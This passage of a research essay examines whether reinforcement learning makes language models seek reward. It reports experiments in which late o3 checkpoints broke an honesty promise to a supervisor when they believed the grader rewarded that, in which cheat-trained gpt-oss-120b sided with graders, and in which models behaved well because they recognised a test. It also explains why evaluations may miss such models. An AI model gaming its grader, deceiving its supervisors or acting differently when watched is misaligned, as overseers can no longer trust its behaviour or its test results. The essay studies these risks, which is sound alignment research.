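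They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while the balance between other parties changed little. In one task, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

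| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late model therefore mostly broke its promise when it believed only the grader wanted it broken, and mostly kept it when it believed only the leadership wanted it broken.

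Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results show that policy-gradient training can produce models whose behavior depends heavily on what they think the grader rewards. They don't directly refute Turner's claim that reward won't become a model's main goal for its own sake, because the measure doesn't distinguish between a model that values approval in itself, one that uses approval to protect some other goal, and one that has simply learned that thinking about the grader works. Turner's account would predict the third if such thinking had led to high scores. But this gives developers limited reassurance, since in all three cases the model may follow a distorted reward when it conflicts with their wishes.

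The finding may not generalize. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the model may have less knowledge of its own situation. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the coding tasks they tested.

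### When training favors reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward never mentions it. Let z(y) be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. From the closed form for the best policy under the KL penalty, the trait's frequency changes as the penalty weakens by

dE[z]/d(1/β) = Cov(r, z)

The covariance on the right is positive if responses with the trait score higher on average. Suppose 10% of an assistant's responses involve reasoning about the grader, and these always score 0.2 more than the rest. With β = 0.1, their share rises to 45%. If they score the same as the rest, the share stays at 10%.

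*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track traits that spread in language models even though the reward doesn't target them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. If a developer spreads the same number of updates over 100 kinds of tasks instead of 10, a habit that helps with only one kind gets a tenth of the practice, while working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them and gets as much practice as before.

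*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model, in which reasoning about reward can prevail even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. This would fit the difference between o3 and Olmo 3 if o3's training was more varied, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

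### What reward-seeking would mean for an outcome-trained reward

If Turner's account fits the trained model, a distortion in the reward matters mainly through the habits it reinforces. A bonus for checking answers produces an assistant that keeps checking its answers after training, when nobody is scoring them. A mistaken high score for an answer the policy never gives does no harm until the policy gives that answer in a later training run. The developer can concentrate on the policy's behavior and discard the reward.

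In an earlier example, the reward model gave a score of 5 to a worthless answer that the starting policy produced once in a million times. A reward-seeking model might not need to find that answer by chance. If it can work out what its grader overrates, it could produce the answer deliberately. Distortions in r also increase the reward for such reasoning. A model that thinks about the grader scores no better than one that just tries to help where r matches good judgment, but it scores higher where r includes an unexplained bonus. The covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is then positive, so the trait spreads.

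Changing the reward repeatedly might strengthen this effect. An assistant trained on many versions of r, with different bonuses and penalties, gains less from fixed habits and more from noticing what the current version rewards. This is an extrapolation from the prediction about varied training, and the experiments with Dynalize did not test for it. A developer could reduce the risk by using the search only to find a reward, then training a new policy on the final version.

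Testing the finished policy can reveal bad habits if the tests cover the right situations and don't share u's faults. It is much less reliable for detecting reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that expects u to decide its score will do well on u, so the outer problem can't distinguish it from a model that follows the designer's intentions. Tests that openly describe a conflict between the grader and the users can fail too. Højmark and colleagues show models recognizing such a test and siding with the users because they think an evaluator wants to see that.

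Training against bad behavior when it appears may teach the model only what graders reward in that situation. Changing the model's beliefs by fine-tuning avoids some of these problems, but it is slower and has worked so far only on a narrow range of tasks. A developer could use it to compare a policy trained on a label-fitted reward with one trained on an outcome-trained version of that reward, measuring how strongly each policy's behavior favors what its grader rewards. None of these studies has made this comparison. The result should stay out of u, because a search that used it would start selecting rewards whose policies pass the test.
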